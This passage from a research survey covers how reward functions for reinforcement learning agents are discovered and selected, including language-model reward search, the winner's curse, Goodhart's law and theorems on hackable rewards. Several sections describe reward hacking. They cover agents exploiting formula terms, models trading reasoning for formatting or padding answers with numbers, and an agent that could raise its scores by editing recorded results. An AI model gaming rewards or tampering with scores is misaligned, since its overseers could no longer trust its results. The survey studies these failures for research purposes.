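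Its successor, DiscoRL, matches or outperforms leading hand-designed algorithms on several benchmarks, including environments not used to discover it, according to *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). The rule came from a large population of agents that all used it while learning in different environments. Its predictions capture upcoming events, such as large rewards, and how random the agent's policy will be.

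In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) later tested the released version, Disco103, on quite different learners, using it to train small networks on six tasks with five agents per task. Disco103 did better than DQN, an older hand-designed algorithm, on two tasks (for example, 874 points against 409 on the game Qbert) and worse on the other four.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. In short runs of a navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.07. But when the trained agent worked with its partner's original, untrained version, the return was 0.12 lower than before training, so the agent's own skill had declined while the team improved. Results were better in a cooking game, where agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, against 2.99 for agents trained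 with a hand-designed method.

A learned rule can be a program instead of a neural network. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) have language models write update rules as code. Programs change in discrete steps, so the search can't use a meta-gradient. It uses evolution instead, testing each candidate with 25 full training runs. One generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs. People can read the winning code, but it describes a training procedure, so they would still have to work out which behaviour that procedure favours.

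## What happens when language models write and select the rewards?

Most random edits to a computer program break it. A language model has learned from a lot of code, so the programs it edits usually still run, and its edits often serve a purpose. It can also invent new terms for a reward function, such as a bonus for keeping a robot's gripper level.

### The loop that Eureka introduced

Eureka, published in 2023, set the pattern for most later systems. A search for the can robot's reward would go like this.

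1. The prompt contains the task in words and the source code of the simulated office, so the model can see which variables a reward may use.
2. The model writes a batch of 16 reward functions in Python, each a sum of named terms.
3. The system trains a robot on each and scores it by the number of cans in the bin.
4. The best reward function goes back into the prompt, along with its score and statistics on how each term changed during training. If the term for approaching cans rose quickly while the can count stayed at zero, the model can shrink that term or add one for grasping.
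5. The model writes the next batch, and the cycle repeats a few times.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) points out that using language models to write and select rewards automates only part of the work, because a person still has to write the measure that scores the agents.

The Eureka paper also measured how strongly its rewards correlated with human-written ones for the same simulated robots. Most of the correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. Agents trained on Eureka's rewards still did better on most tasks than agents trained on the human-written ones, and much better in a few cases where the correlation was negative.

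The human-written rewards were also training aids with extra terms, so a weak correlation with them doesn't mean that Eureka's agents pursued something other than the task. But it undercuts the hopeful argument that a model trained on human text will write roughly the reward a person would have written.

### A proposer that learns from its trials

Eureka never updates its language model, so the result of a trial affects only later prompts. Cheng and colleagues also train the model that proposes rewards, in a system called DERL (Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning), first published in December 2025. That model is small (0.5 billion parameters) and writes only arithmetic formulas over signals that the researchers supply.

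The main tests used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which a language model types commands to complete chores, such as putting a watch in a safe. The first signal, $g_1$, is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The other three depend on labels. The agent labels each action, for instance as exploration or planning, and a simple rule checks whether the action fits its label, which gives a score for that step. The signals $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ are the average step scores over the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One formula that DERL found was

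$$R = g_1 + g_2 \cdot \frac{g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3}.$$

Suppose an agent completes a task in six steps with step scores of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The scores average 0.5, 1 and 0 over the first, middle and last thirds, so the reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0 = 1.25.

With this formula, a successful attempt always earns at least 2/3 and a failed one at most 1/2, so no single failure can beat a success. But even a sensible-looking formula like this one can give a higher average reward to an agent that succeeds less often. An agent that always fails, but has perfect step scores in the first two thirds of each attempt and zeros in the last, earns 0.5 per attempt. An agent that completes half its tasks with the opposite pattern of step scores averages 1/6. These are extreme cases that a real agent may never approach.

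Each round of the search has four steps.

1. The proposer writes eight formulas.
2. The system trains a separate agent on each formula, using 80% of the training tasks.
3. It measures each agent's success rate on the remaining 20%. A formula that fails to run gets 0.
4. It uses these success rates as the proposer's own reward, so formulas that beat the batch average become more likely.

In the basic version, a fresh agent then trains on the best formula from the last round. A second version starts each round's agents from the best agent of the previous round, much like population-based training. It produces a sequence of formulas, and a fresh agent trains on them in order. The basic search required between 40 and 128 training runs, while the second required about as much training as eight full runs.

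To test generalisation, Cheng and colleagues ran the search and trained agents on four of ALFWorld's six task types, then tested the final agents on the other two. They did the same kind of test in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks. The table gives success rates on the unseen types, averaged over four runs.

| Reward | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 29.7% | 10.9% |
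| Plain average of the four signals | 30.5% | 18.0% |
| Best earlier method, with a hand-designed reward | 56.3% | 26.5% |
| DERL, one formula | 65.0% | 30.1% |
| DERL, sequence of formulas | 76.4% | 31.3% |

Using the outer objective as the reward (first row) gives the worst results, as expected for a bounded agent. In ALFWorld the plain average does only slightly better, so most of the gain there comes from how the formulas combine the signals.

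The formulas also became more stable during the search. Cheng and colleagues call a formula stable if it is a weighted sum or has a bounded range. They call it unstable if it multiplies signals without bounding the result, as in $g_1 \cdot (g_2 + 0.2) \cdot g_3$, where one signal near zero can bring the whole reward close to zero. In a nine-round ALFWorld run, unstable formulas were common at first and stable ones dominated by the end, although the proposer's training included no mention of stability.

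In another run, three of the first eight formulas scored 0, and the average success rate was 44%. By the fourth round, the average was 87% and the worst formula reached 82%. Most of this improvement came from the language model no longer writing formulas that failed to run or penalised success.

Among formulas that worked, the scores were much less informative. In the fourth round the proposer wrote the same formula three times, and the agents trained on it scored 87.5%, 89.3% and 87.9%. That formula gives a small bonus for good step scores in the last third of an attempt. The formula in the worked example penalises them, and it scored 85.9% in one round and 89.8% in another. So the search had little basis for deciding whether the reward should favour or discourage matching labels late in an attempt.

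Cheng and colleagues also tested DERL with a faulty signal on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They reversed the sign of the signal that rewarded answers in the required format, so that it penalised them instead. The proposer learned to give this signal a negative weight, which undid the reversal. The final model solved 77.8% of the test problems, compared with 79.2% with the original signals and 75.8% with a reward for correct answers only.

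This is useful if the sign is a mistake, but the proposer, like Gupta and colleagues' method for cancelling bad hints, cannot distinguish a mistaken penalty from a deliberate one. It could even turn a deliberate penalty into a bonus, which would reward the can robot for taking half-full cans off people's desks.

On GSM8K, the trained proposer did modestly better than a frozen model or random search. Formulas from a frozen GPT-4o, which saw the previous round's scores in its prompt, led to 77.2%, and random formulas led to 76.5%. The trained proposer's formulas improved from 75.1% to 78.3% over seven rounds, while GPT-4o's stayed flat.

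All these results are success rates on benchmark tasks. Cheng and colleagues did not test how the agents behave outside those tasks or whether they exploit the formulas, for example by choosing actions because their labels are easy to match. They warn that generated rewards can encode unintended incentives and recommend that people inspect the formulas before deployment. These formulas are short enough to make that feasible.

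### Larger gains, and where they come from

Several newer systems keep Eureka's basic loop and change how the model uses past trials. In one conventional search that Li and colleagues logged, 79% of the candidates never appeared in a later prompt. Their system, ARBO (September 2026), lets a language model agent search files on every earlier trial, including scores, training curves and error messages. The agent keeps notes on what went wrong and writes the next batch of candidates.

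Training and scoring happen outside the agent's workspace, and the agent has no tool that can start an evaluation or alter a recorded score. This separation matters more than it did for Eureka, because the agent can run commands and might otherwise raise its scores by editing them.

On ten tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, ARBO's rewards led to an average success rate of 91.8%, which is 29.9% above the mean of five other language model searches and 16% above the best of them, Eureka. In a simulated power grid, the gain over the mean was 192.8%, partly because most of the other methods failed to complete a single scenario. On traffic signals, where feedback comes at every step, all the methods performed almost equally well. Agents rewarded only for success had a 1.4% success rate on the robot-hand tasks, so a search limited to rewards close to the outer objective would have found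 almost nothing that worked there.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) gives the language model three roles. One writes unconventional rewards, another makes cautious repairs to the best reward so far, and the third combines two good ones. A shared pool keeps the five best rewards from all rounds, whereas Eureka can lose a good reward if the next batch is worse. Across six tasks, R2E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46, on a scale where 0 is the performance of agents rewarded only for success and 1 is that of agents given the human-written reward.

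One task accounts for much of that difference. In the cabinet-opening task, the human-written reward did so badly that R2E's score on this scale is about 8. Without that task, the averages would be 1.36 for R2E and 1.13 for Eureka, a much smaller improvement.

*READY* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the method outside robotics, to find rewards for neural networks that tune optimisation algorithms. It reports that a reward found for one of these tuning methods could improve another.

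In Cardenoso and Caarls's LEARN-Opt, language models also write the outer objective. The user describes the system and the task in plain words. The models then select what to measure, write code to measure it and write a rule for ranking the trained agents. Three evaluators built this way vote on the best reward in each round.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and a version of Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, mostly with a small, cheap model. The best LEARN-Opt reward matched or beat the best Eureka reward on most tasks. But with new random seeds, the average reward from either system did worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks.

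A seed fixes the random numbers in a training run, and LEARN-Opt used the same seed throughout its search. With that seed, its best reward for the cabinet task produced a robot that held the drawer open for 82% of the time steps. Robots trained on the same reward with four new seeds averaged 52%, and the results varied widely between runs. Cardenoso and Caarls acknowledge that the rewards may overfit to a single seed. They note that this does no harm to someone who only wants the policy that the search found. Reusing the reward, or making claims about it, requires results from new seeds.

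A four-legged robot that had to run as fast as possible reached an average speed of 5.3 on new seeds when LEARN-Opt used its own measures, compared with 7.0 when the search used a human-written one. Letting a model choose the measure also adds a new source of error to the specification gap, because "open the cabinet" can mean different things to the designer and the model.

### Choosing what to score

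A success check is easy to run and hard to dispute, but it records only whether the agent reached the end state. If a robot knocks over a lamp while taking a can to the bin, the check still records a success.

In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to handwritten measures, which is that anyone who could write a good measure of driving could probably also write a good reward for it. This argument is convincing for driving, where much of what makes a driver good is hard to put into words. It is less convincing for opening a drawer, where success is easy to check but happens too rarely to learn from.

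REvolve uses human preferences as the outer objective. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions per generation, and the system trains an agent on each. Ten people each watch 20 pairs of video clips, 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better behaviour in each pair. The chess rating system Elo turns these choices into scores. The viewers also tick boxes for what they liked and disliked, and this feedback goes into the next prompts.

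After seven generations, a new group of viewers compared the best agents from several methods. In simulated driving, REvolve's agent had an Elo score of 1575, compared with 1586 for a skilled human driver, 1529 for the same search with a handwritten measure instead of human feedback, and 1397 for an expert-designed reward. On the usual Elo scale, the gap between REvolve's two versions means viewers would prefer the one with human feedback about 57% of the time. Each method had only two runs because one generation of driving agents took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors.

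A short clip can't show much about rare events or slow damage, and Elo scores only rank agents against each other, so the top-ranked agent may still be bad. Hazra and colleagues also trained new agents with the winning driving reward in two unfamiliar settings. In the first, the agents lasted 1,146 of 1,500 steps on average. In the second, which had heavier traffic, they lasted 135 of 1,000, while the human driver completed every step. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the agents' vision sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars.

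The handwritten measure barely registered this failure. It gave the agents 0.68 in heavy traffic and the human driver 0.75.

Selecting rewards with expert demonstrations requires neither a written measure nor a live judge. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes reward code that should give higher values to states from expert demonstrations than to other states. The system keeps the programs that best separate the two groups and shows the model the states those programs got wrong. In two of its three test settings, GRACE trained no agents during the search, so it selected rewards by how well they fit the data, not by what an agent learned from them.

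With eight demonstrations per task, GRACE's rewards reached perfect accuracy on all 20 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with doors, keys and boxes. On most of the tasks with detailed results, agents trained on these rewards did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But on a new task that Sapora and colleagues designed, which involved opening a matching door, agents succeeded 35% of the time with GRACE's reward and 79% with the true one. On another task, an accurate reward left agents stuck until the language model rewrote it to rise steadily along the expert's path. As Razin and colleagues found with reward models for language models, accuracy alone does not make a reward easy to learn from.

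In BabyAI, the other states came from an untrained agent, which rarely reaches anything interesting. A program can therefore score perfect accuracy without being tested on the states that only a skilled agent would find. For the can robot, a program that counts cans in the bin would perfectly separate expert tidying from random wandering, but it would also give the highest reward to a robot that emptied all the cans from the office fridge into the bin.

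Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use demonstrations differently. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network estimates $x$, the logarithm of a ratio, for each state and action. The ratio is how often the expert reaches that state and takes that action, divided by how often the learner does. A formula then turns $x$ into a reward. Researchers usually derive this formula so that raising the reward reduces a known measure of the difference between learner and expert.

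Chirra and colleagues instead had a language model evolve the formula. They scored each candidate by how far the trained agent's behaviour was from the expert's, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least amount of shifting that would turn one distribution into the other. After 200 candidates and three hours on one small arcade game, the winner was

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}} \cdot \left[\tanh(x) + 1\right].$$

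Where learner and expert are equally common, $x$ is 0 and the reward is 0.25. At $x = -2$, which Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour, the reward is only 0.002. The standard formula, from the GAIL method, gives 0.69 and 0.13 at the same points, so near-random behaviour still gets a fair amount of reward.

Compared with GAIL, the new formula reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the normalised score by 12.5% on the game used in the search. It also did well on other games, on simulated bodies and with a different learning algorithm, although GAIL did better under two of five ways of stabilising the second network. A separate search on a different game found the same formula among its top five, so the first search probably didn't find it by chance.

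The new formula does not correspond to any standard measure of difference, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore lacks theoretical guarantees. They gave up the mathematical link between reward and objective for better results. Their outer objective also uses the expert as the standard, so an agent that copies the expert's bad habits scores better than one that avoids them.

### Signs of reward hacking

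An outer search removes some reward hacking. If a robot earns its reward by lifting the same can all day, few cans reach the bin, so the search drops that reward. A hack can survive if it doesn't lower the outer objective or if it appears only after the search ends. DERL's ALFWorld search trained each agent for 40 epochs, but the final agent trained for 100, so a hack that takes 60 epochs to learn could not have affected the choice of formula. The final agents' high success rates suggest that no hack seriously damaged task performance, but they don't rule out hacks that leave the success rate unchanged.

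In the Eureka work, a simulated humanoid learned to run fast with a gait that people disliked. After a person's comments were added to the prompt, the next humanoid ran more slowly, and most viewers preferred it. Li and colleagues list a related limitation of ARBO, that an agent may reach a high score through unnatural movements which the proposer would not detect because it receives only text, such as scores and training curves. In both cases the agent scores well on the outer objective, so the fault lies in the specification gap.

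Cheng and colleagues' mathematics experiments contain a clearer incentive to hack. When they simply averaged their four signals, accuracy on GSM8K rose, but accuracy on a harder set of problems fell by up to 4.2 percentage points. They suggest that the model had traded reasoning for formatting. DERL's search avoided this loss because accuracy was its outer objective. Even so, one of the formulas it found was

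$$g_1 + 0.5\, g_2 + 0.1\,(g_3 + g_4),$$

where $g_1$ is for a correct answer, $g_2$ for the required format, $g_3$ for markers such as "Step 1", and $g_4$ for the correct answer appearing anywhere in the text. A correct answer with all the trimmings earns 1.7, and a wrong one in the same format earns 0.6. A model that can't solve a problem could earn another 0.1 by mentioning many numbers in the hope that one is right. Cheng and colleagues do not report whether their models did so.

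Benchmark scores are a poor way to detect such behaviour, because a hack that leaves the success rate unchanged looks the same as honest success. Metoyer's shortcut experiment suggests a more direct test, which is to keep the reward fixed, add an easy way to collect it, and see whether the agent uses that shortcut. For DERL in ALFWorld, the shortcut could be a useless action that always fits its label.

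## How much does a good score tell us about the selected reward?

An outer search ranks reward functions by the score of the agents trained on them. A high score is evidence that a reward works for one learner in one set of environments. It is much weaker evidence about what the reward would favour elsewhere, because very different rewards can earn the same score.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

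Suppose every simulated office has a kitchen and a locked laboratory. One candidate reward gives the can robot 1 for each can in the bin. A second adds 5 for each glass flask from the laboratory. Robots trained on the two rewards receive the same reward at every step, so with the same random seed they learn the same policy and get the same score. The difference between the two rewards matters only once someone unlocks the laboratory.

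*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward leave behaviour in a fixed environment the same. For an agent that acts optimally, these include multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential-based shaping, and any change in situations the agent can't reach, such as the locked laboratory. They also include shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same.

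For example, suppose both rooms are open and the robot can board a cart that takes it to either room with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for arriving in either room. Another gives 11 for the kitchen and −9 for the laboratory. Boarding the cart is worth 1 on average under both rewards, so they have the same optimal policies. In a new building where the cart always goes to the laboratory, boarding is worth 1 under the first reward and −9 under the second.

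Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action has different outcome probabilities in the old and new environments, its average reward in the new one could be any number without affecting optimal behaviour in the old one. The proof works by shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes, so it requires that the reward can depend on where the action leads, not only on the state and the action.

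In practice, a robot with little training time may learn more slowly from the reward of 11 or −9 than from a steady 1, because the first is noisier, and so score lower. The search can then distinguish two rewards that the theory treats as equivalent, but only by how easy they are to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for a simplified language model. With 1,000 possible outputs, training with a reward model that ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly can improve the true quality of the outputs faster than training with one that ranks every pair correctly.

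More varied environments help distinguish the two rewards. If the cart in a second office goes to the kitchen only 30% of the time, boarding is worth 1 under the first reward and −3 under the second, so robots trained on the two rewards behave differently there. But, as with rare driving hazards, an average score barely reflects this difference if the environments that reveal it are uncommon. For policies, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) similarly proves that training for the highest average score can produce a nearly optimal policy that pursues the wrong goal after a change of environment, whereas training to minimise the worst-case regret rules this out.

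*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating a handwritten reward as an observation about what its designer wants, interpreted in light of the environments the designer had in mind. A selected reward needs the same caution, since its score is evidence only about the environments used in the search. The same ambiguity arises in the trained agent. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that infinitely many functions can match the training data and diverge elsewhere, and that which one is learned depends on the biases of the training process.

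### The winner's luck

Suppose a search tries 200 rewards, and each one trains a robot that truly succeeds 70% of the time. With 84 pass-or-fail test runs per robot, the measured success rates have a standard deviation of about 5 points. The highest of 200 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring robot appears to succeed about 84% of the time. On a retest, it falls back to about 70%. The apparent gain of 14 points is measurement noise, and the search has in effect picked a reward at random.

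Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Equal candidates are the worst case, because real differences between candidates can only reduce the inflation, as *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for normally distributed scores. If the candidates' errors are independent, the winner's score is too high by an average of

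$$\kappa_K \, \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}},$$

where $e$ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, $s$ is that of the true success rates, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (2.75 for 200 candidates). If the true rates in the example also had a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner would appear to succeed about 89% of the time and would truly succeed about 80% of the time.

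Hu and Tang tested language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. An outer search selects reward functions in the same way. The final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unused questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. They also tested GEPA, a prompt optimiser, starting from its own best earlier result. With 16 questions, it reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve whole runs.

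Retesting the same robot corrects only for lucky test runs. Luck in training shows up only when new robots are trained with the same reward, as happened with LEARN-Opt's cabinet reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found a similar problem in rewards learned from preferences. Some worked for the policy that had trained alongside them but could not be used to train a new one from scratch.

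Selection can even leave the designer worse off. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that in about 10% of cases, a search over a learning algorithm's settings chose settings that did worse on new data than the default or the first ones tried. Re-scoring the selected reward in fresh environments with fresh seeds removes the average bias in its score. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a statistical correction for when these are unavailable.

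### Errors that survive a retest

If the outer objective is an imperfect measure of the intended goal, selection also favours reward functions that score well because of its errors. Suppose a robot's can count equals the value of its tidying plus an error, which is the number of half-full cans it takes off desks. The formula above still applies, but $e$ now measures how much robots differ in taking cans off desks. If they differ as much in this as in real tidying, about half of the winner's apparent advantage comes from taking cans off desks. A retest would not reveal this, since the robot would take the cans again.

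This is one form of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In this form, the measure is the true value mixed with independent noise. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) considers it the most fundamental form and the hardest to avoid.

The effect of selecting harder on a measure depends on how often extreme errors occur. The number of cans on desks is limited, but a simulator bug that counts the same can thousands of times could produce an enormous score. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), harder selection keeps helping if extreme errors are rarer than extreme true values, but as such errors become more common, it stops helping and can eventually do harm.

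*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies language models trained with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If extreme errors in the reward are rare enough, loosening the penalty lets the true value rise without limit. If they are common, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured seemed to be of the safer kind, but warn that future sources of reward may not be.

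How much a good score tells us also depends on how capable the agent is. In the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true preferences. But a proxy with far less information can still let a sufficiently limited agent improve on the present situation. If this model is roughly right, we should expect weak agents to get good results even with some proxies that would be disastrous for a strong agent.

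### Can a reward be impossible to hack?

A cautious designer might want to accept only rewards that can never conflict with the outer objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how demanding this is. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

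where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher return under one never lowers the return under the other.

Their main theorem covers the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. Two rewards are unhackable on this set only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

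1. Describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward. Each policy is then a point in space, and policies with equal return under a given reward lie on a flat plane.
2. Start from a policy that takes every action with some probability. Small changes to those probabilities can move its point in any available direction. If the planes for the two rewards are different at that point, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, which makes the rewards hackable.
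3. The planes must therefore coincide. Because returns are linear in the counts, policies that tie under one reward then tie under the other everywhere. Since the rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders either, their rankings are identical.

The can robot's selected reward, which gives 0.3 per can and 0.05 per room not visited recently, fails this test. A robot that bins one fewer can and enters seven more such rooms earns 0.05 more reward but gets a lower score. Rescaling and potential-based shaping preserve the ranking of policies, but most of the extra terms that searches have found change it. Nearly all selected rewards are therefore hackable with respect to their outer objective.

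The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are close to optimal, or only those that are close to deterministic, because both sets allow small changes to a policy in every direction.

With a finite set of policies, however, a proxy can differ from the true reward without ever reversing its rankings. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either always or never cleans each room, it has eight policies, and the owner and the proxy never rank two of them in opposite orders. Rankings can reverse if the robot is allowed to choose at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time is worth 1.5 to the owner on average but earns only 0.5 from the proxy. A robot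 that cleans only the attic is worth 1 and earns 1, so the robot that is worth less to the owner gets the higher proxy score.

For any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. Gradually turning the reward into its opposite produces such a partner at the first new tie between policies. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, so no pair has swapped by then. With a continuous range of policies, however, some pair swaps as soon as the ranking starts to change.

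A search that trains 200 robots produces a finite set of policies, and a developer can check whether the selected reward and the outer objective rank any two of them in opposite orders. But a new robot trained on the same reward will probably have a policy outside that set, so the check covers only the tested robots. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the smallest possible set, which contains only a reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward, and can rule out hacking between those two.

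A hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. The definition counts every reversal in the ranking, including those that involve policies training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. It is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if its reward ranks that outcome too low. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition far too restrictive and argues for one that separates reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and specifies how low the true reward must fall before the behaviour counts as hacking. The theorem also assumes a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current situation, so it doesn't directly cover a fitness measure that scores a whole lifetime, or learned rewards that depend on an agent's entire history.

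The same geometry suggests why moderate training is often safe. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) models training as a path through the space of visit counts. At first the path follows the proxy, and the true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the path reaches the boundary of the visit counts that any policy can achieve and has to turn along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The paper proposes stopping training before the true reward starts to fall. An outer search scores its agents wherever their training stops, so a good score doesn't show whether further training would lower the true reward.

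### Low average error, high regret

A reward fitted to data can also be accurate on nearly all of that data and still lead to high regret once an agent optimises the reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A language model produces good outputs, worth 0, and occasionally bad ones, worth −1. An automatic judge scores the good outputs correctly but gives the bad ones 1.

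Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad. The judge's mean squared error on the model's outputs is then only 0.004. Training against the judge multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\beta j}$, where $j$ is the judge's score and β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β at 10, the odds of a bad output rise by a factor of about 22,000, and about 96% of the trained model's outputs are bad.

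Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove when a small error is enough. With a penalty for moving away from the original model, the regret is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot C \cdot \mathrm{Var}_\rho(h - r),$$

where $h$ is the true reward, $r$ the learned one, and ρ the distribution of the data used to measure the error. $C$, the coverage factor, is the largest ratio by which optimisation can raise the probability of an output above its probability in the data. It covers models trained on $r$, on $h$ and on every mixture of the two. In the example $C$ is about 957 and the bound is about 19, which is useless when outputs are worth 0 or −1. If the coverage factor is fixed, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But no fixed error above zero is small enough for every coverage factor.

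Collecting more data of the same kind is an inefficient remedy. Suppose there are 100 different bad outputs and each label corrects the judge on only one output. Under the theorem's conditions, even after 71,000 labels on ordinary outputs, there is a 95% probability that the resulting model produces bad outputs at least 72% of the time. About 1,500 labels would suffice if they were spread over the outputs that optimisation might favour. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge on ordinary outputs left the reward hacking in place, while correcting the judge on outputs that optimisation might favour reduced it.

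Holding back part of the data for checking doesn't solve the problem either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an accurate model is built on data from a randomised trial and checked on separate data. The recommended treatment still has no benefit, because it lies in a region with few data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as the same kind of shift. Its method repeatedly refits the reward model during training, giving more weight to data that resemble the current policy's outputs, and gets better results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

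*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In its model, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the policy may move from the original. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation adds no true reward and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The results fit this law well, though in some settings $\log M$ without the square root fits about equally well.

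These results apply only partly to rewards found by search. They apply in full to GRACE when it selects reward code by its fit to demonstrations without training any agents. They also apply when the outer objective is a model fitted to human judgements, because the search then exploits that model's errors.

A search that trains an agent on each candidate reward and scores the agent directly does not rely on how well the reward fits data. It also tends to drop rewards whose hacks lower the score, which is an advantage over fitting a reward to data and hoping that it still works when an agent optimises it. But the search can still miss hacks that appear only with longer training, a stronger learner or a new building. Scoring agents trained for much longer than the one the developer plans to deploy would be the closest equivalent to labelling the outputs that optimisation might favour.

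## What can be proved about a selected reward?

Some guarantees hold before a search starts because they follow from the form of the rewards it can propose. The best-known example is in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which proved that potential-based shaping leaves a task's optimal policies unchanged. So if the designer fixes the task's reward and lets the search choose only the potential Φ, every candidate has the same optimal policies as the task's reward.

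### Why the shaping terms cancel

At each step the agent receives the task's reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). As in the sum for planning agents, the discounted shaping terms over $T$ steps add up to $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, because the contribution of each state in between is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

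Suppose the can robot moves between its dock, a corridor and a kitchen, with potentials of 1, 2 and 3 and a discount factor of 0.9. Moving from the dock to the corridor earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and moving back earns 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. The task's reward is 1 for each step the robot stays in the kitchen, binning cans. The table gives discounted totals for three routines that start at the dock.

| Routine | Task reward | Shaping | Total |
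|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen and stay there | 8.1 | −1 | 7.1 |
| Go back and forth between dock and corridor | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Stay at the dock | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If each entry to the corridor instead earned a plain bonus of 2, going back and forth would earn 10.5 and working in the kitchen only 10.1, so the best routine would never reach a can. A well-known simulated bicycle failed in this way. It was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), this failure motivated the 1999 theorem.

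Because every return shifts by the same amount, the theorem also covers policies that are not optimal. A policy within 0.1 of the best return under the shaped reward is also within 0.1 of the best under the task's reward. A search over Φ alone cannot change what an optimal agent does, even if it selects a poor Φ. Bai and colleagues describe one such search, in which Elfwing and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to evolve the weights of a shaping potential for agents that had to capture food.

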